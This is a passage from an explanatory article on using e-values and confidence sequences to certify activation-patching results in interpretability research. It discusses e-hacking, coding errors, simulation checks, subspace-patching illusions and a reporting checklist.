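Keeping the old result fixes this. Ramdas and Wang explain that the e-value of a follow-up experiment can multiply the earlier one, even if the earlier result prompted the follow-up. If the product has to reach 20, the second experiment needs an e-value of only 4 when the first ended at 5, but 50 when the first ended at 0.4. Slides from a talk published by VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, contrast this with the common habit of pooling data from successive studies and recalculating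 the p-value, which inflates the error rate.

The guarantee still holds after a change of threshold if the researcher fixed a betting rule for every candidate mean in advance. They can then apply that rule to the saved scores and report the resulting lower limit. Choosing new bets to suit the new threshold would invalidate the guarantee.

The researcher may also choose the error level after seeing the data, though not the e-value's formula, as Grünwald (2022) shows in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*. With a final wealth of 100, for example, they could report a level of 0.01. A level chosen this way has a weaker meaning. If each false claim counts as 1 divided by its reported level, and everything else counts as 0, the average count is at most 1. This does not mean that only 1% of the claims reported at 0.01 are false. The wealth must also be the value on stopping, not an earlier peak, because the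 decision to stop must depend only on data already seen (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026).

Switching scores midway changes the claim. Suppose the gambler bets on recovery in logits for 100 runs and on recovery in probabilities after that. From a wealth of 20, the researcher can then conclude only that at least one of the two means is above the threshold. If the researcher rescores the old runs and keeps whichever score looks better, even that conclusion no longer follows. A researcher who changes the score needs new runs and should mention both scores in the report.

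### Choosing the better bound, and e-hacking

Two 95% bounds on the same data can each be valid, but reporting whichever is tighter can raise the error rate to 10%. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, so the researcher can average the e-values behind the two bounds and require the average to reach 20 before ruling out a value.

Multiplying the two gamblers' wealth is not valid here because both bet on the same scores. If they place identical bets and each reaches 4.5, the product is above 20, although the chance of reaching 4.5 under the null hypothesis can be as high as 22%.

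Ramdas and colleagues use the term e-hacking for running many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the one that made the most money. The VVSOR slides describe e-hacking as harder than p-hacking, but possible.

Suppose a researcher computes the wealth for every constant bet, positive or negative, and reports the largest. If the average score is z standard errors from the candidate mean, the largest wealth is roughly exp(z²/2), which reaches 20 at z = 2.45. At a single look, this happens by chance 1.4% of the time. Keeping the overall error rate to 5% over ten looks requires a rate of at most 1.07% at each look, so with ten looks the overall error rate exceeds 5%. With unlimited looks, this threshold is certain to produce a false rejection, as is any threshold set at a fixed number of standard errors.

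A reader can sometimes correct for a researcher reporting only the best result from several rules. If the researcher tried k rules from a list fixed in advance, the average wealth across those rules is at least the best wealth divided by k. A reported wealth of 60 that was the best of five therefore counts as at least 12, which may not be enough to certify the claim.

Ramdas and colleagues recommend registering the analysis beforehand. Registering the bet also lets an editor see and judge what the researcher expects. For example, a bet of 0.56 against a success rate of 0.90 implies that the researcher expects a rate of 0.95.

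### Late bets, wrong weights and missing candidates

Sokolova and Sokolov stress that the gambler must choose each bet before seeing the outcome. The usual coding error is a misplaced line that makes the program update the bet with the newest score and then apply the updated bet to that same score. If the log contains the scores and the researcher registered a correct rule, anyone can recompute the wealth.

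If a program computes the scores for a whole batch of interventions and then uses them to pick which interventions to record, no weighting can correct the average, and the researcher needs new runs.

Wrong weights are easier to detect, because correct weights have a mean of 1. In the earlier example of easy and hard interventions, the mixing share a was 0.5 and the true failure rate was 0.049. If the program computed the weights as though a were 0.3, the weighted failure rate would tend to 0.066 and the average weight to 0.79. With correct weights, the average over 2,000 runs would usually fall within 0.04 of 1, so an average of 0.79 would be strong evidence that the weights are wrong. An average near 1 doesn't prove that they are right. If the log contains the true sampling probabilities, the researcher can recompute the weights and apply the registered rule again.

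A reader can't tell from the reported numbers whether the researcher tested other circuits and left them out. A wealth of 25 is enough for one circuit chosen in advance, but the best of 40 circuits would need a wealth of 800 under a Bonferroni correction. The number of forward passes in the log may show that the researcher tested more circuits than the paper mentions. To guard against such omissions, He and colleagues ran each live audit once and reported the outcome of every claim they had registered.

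### Testing the code on a known answer

A researcher can test the program on artificial scores with a known mean:

1. Generate successes with probability 0.90 and pass them through the same code as the real experiment, including any sampler and weights.
2. After every run, check whether the interval excludes 0.90. If it ever does, count the experiment as a miss. This amounts to stopping at the worst possible moment.
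3. Repeat the experiment many times and compare the share of misses with α.

Suppose a fault raises the miss rate to 7% when the guarantee allows 5%. A researcher who runs about 820 simulated experiments and treats 52 or more misses as a sign of a fault will detect it about 80% of the time. If the program's miss rate is actually 5%, this rule gives a false alarm less than 5% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting the fault requires about 1,170 experiments. With the 500 experiments in Asiaee's coverage check, the chance would be about 60%.

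Correct betting programs usually miss less often than α, so a faulty program can miss more often than it should and still stay below α. A second check avoids sampling error by computing the final wealth for every possible sequence of outcomes. Ten runs that each succeed or fail have only 1,024 such sequences. If the candidate is the true mean, the average wealth, weighted by the probability of each sequence, must be exactly 1. With the betting rule that Asiaee uses and a true mean of 0.5, updating the bet one line too early would raise the average to 1.25 after a single run.

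### Whether the score captures the mechanism

Asiaee distinguishes estimation from identification. Estimation means measuring a stated quantity from limited data, while identification means determining whether that quantity can reveal the mechanism at all. A confidence sequence helps only with estimation.

The best-known example comes from subspace patching, which replaces a component's activation only along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. Units h₁ and h₃ copy the input, h₂ is always 0, and the output is 2 × h₂ + h₃. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a donor input of 3.

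| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the sum h₁ + h₂, keep the difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch both h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the sum gives a recovery of 1 for every pair of inputs, so a gambler would soon certify a mean recovery above 0.90. The claim would be true, but the network normally computes its output through h₃ alone, and the patch turns on h₂, which no ordinary input does.

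Makelov and colleagues suggest repeating the patch without the part of the direction that can't affect the output. In this network, that part is h₁. Patching h₂ alone does nothing, which exposes the illusion. If the effect had remained, it would have been evidence against an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern on the indirect-object task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. However, a direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location, so this comparison alone can't distinguish real effects from illusory ones.

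*Whose Effect Is It?* cites a 2024 reply, which argued that such effects can still be meaningful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from natural activations into harmless ones, which don't affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which switch on hidden pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that a patch can switch on such a pathway even when the change is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs, so checking the size of the change is not enough to rule this out.

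*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by looking for nearly independent subspaces instead of those with the largest patching effect. The misleading split in the tiny network would fail that test, because h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ are always equal on ordinary inputs.

### What interventions can identify

Observing behaviour alone can reveal even less. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have the same output probabilities at a chosen delay after the input. Tests at that delay can never tell the networks apart, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Their 30 small recurrent networks all tracked parity perfectly. Ten of these needed two hidden units to pass on the parity in more than 90% of interventions, nineteen needed three and one needed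 four.

Interventions reveal more, but they also have limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that activation patching shows a set of components is sufficient to change the output, on average, over the tested prompts, but not that the set is necessary or unique. In GPT-2 small, for example, restoring the three name-copying heads recovers 96% of the behaviour, but disabling them reduces it by only 5% because other heads take over.

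Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They consider claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This view seems too strong for simple edits to a deterministic network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the heads removed. Deciding which other components to hold fixed in the rerun is harder.

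Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims should list their assumptions, for example that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for this, though six discussed some assumptions. They also found no such section in a further audit of 30 papers, but they checked only abstracts and basic details, where one would be unlikely to appear.

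Their criticism also applies to confidence bounds. An interval of 0.96 ± 0.005 looks more authoritative than a bare 0.96, but it provides no more evidence about whether the patch follows the model's normal computation. The added precision may even discourage people from checking this.

Defenders of statistical methods reply that stating the estimand lets readers criticise the choice of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a researcher can still pick a task that favours a preferred explanation, but argues that readers can then see and dispute that choice. Asiaee makes a similar case.

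The tiny network suggests that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. "Patch the sum of h₁ and h₂" describes the intervention completely, but a reader can't detect the dormant unit from that description. The second experiment, with the disconnected part removed, reveals it. If the estimand is stated clearly, other researchers can design that experiment and use a confidence sequence to judge when its result is reliable.

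### A reporting checklist

An appendix to Asiaee's paper contains a short checklist covering the target distribution, the confidence sequence, adaptive sampling and multiple comparisons. A fuller version would ask a report to state:

1. The input distribution, the intervention distribution and the exact score, including any clipping.
2. The number of distinct prompts and templates, and whether the claim extends to new ones.
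3. The threshold, error level and betting rule, and when the researcher fixed them.
4. The confidence sequence or the wealth on stopping, with the total number of runs.
5. Every restart, abandoned attempt and change of plan.
6. For adaptive sampling, the sampler's probabilities, the mixing share and the average weight.
7. The number of candidates, scores and betting rules tried, and the correction for them. Without a correction, the report should describe its intervals as optimistic.
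8. The results of simulations with a known answer, and the code.
9. What the claim assumes about the mechanism, and which control experiment tests that assumption.
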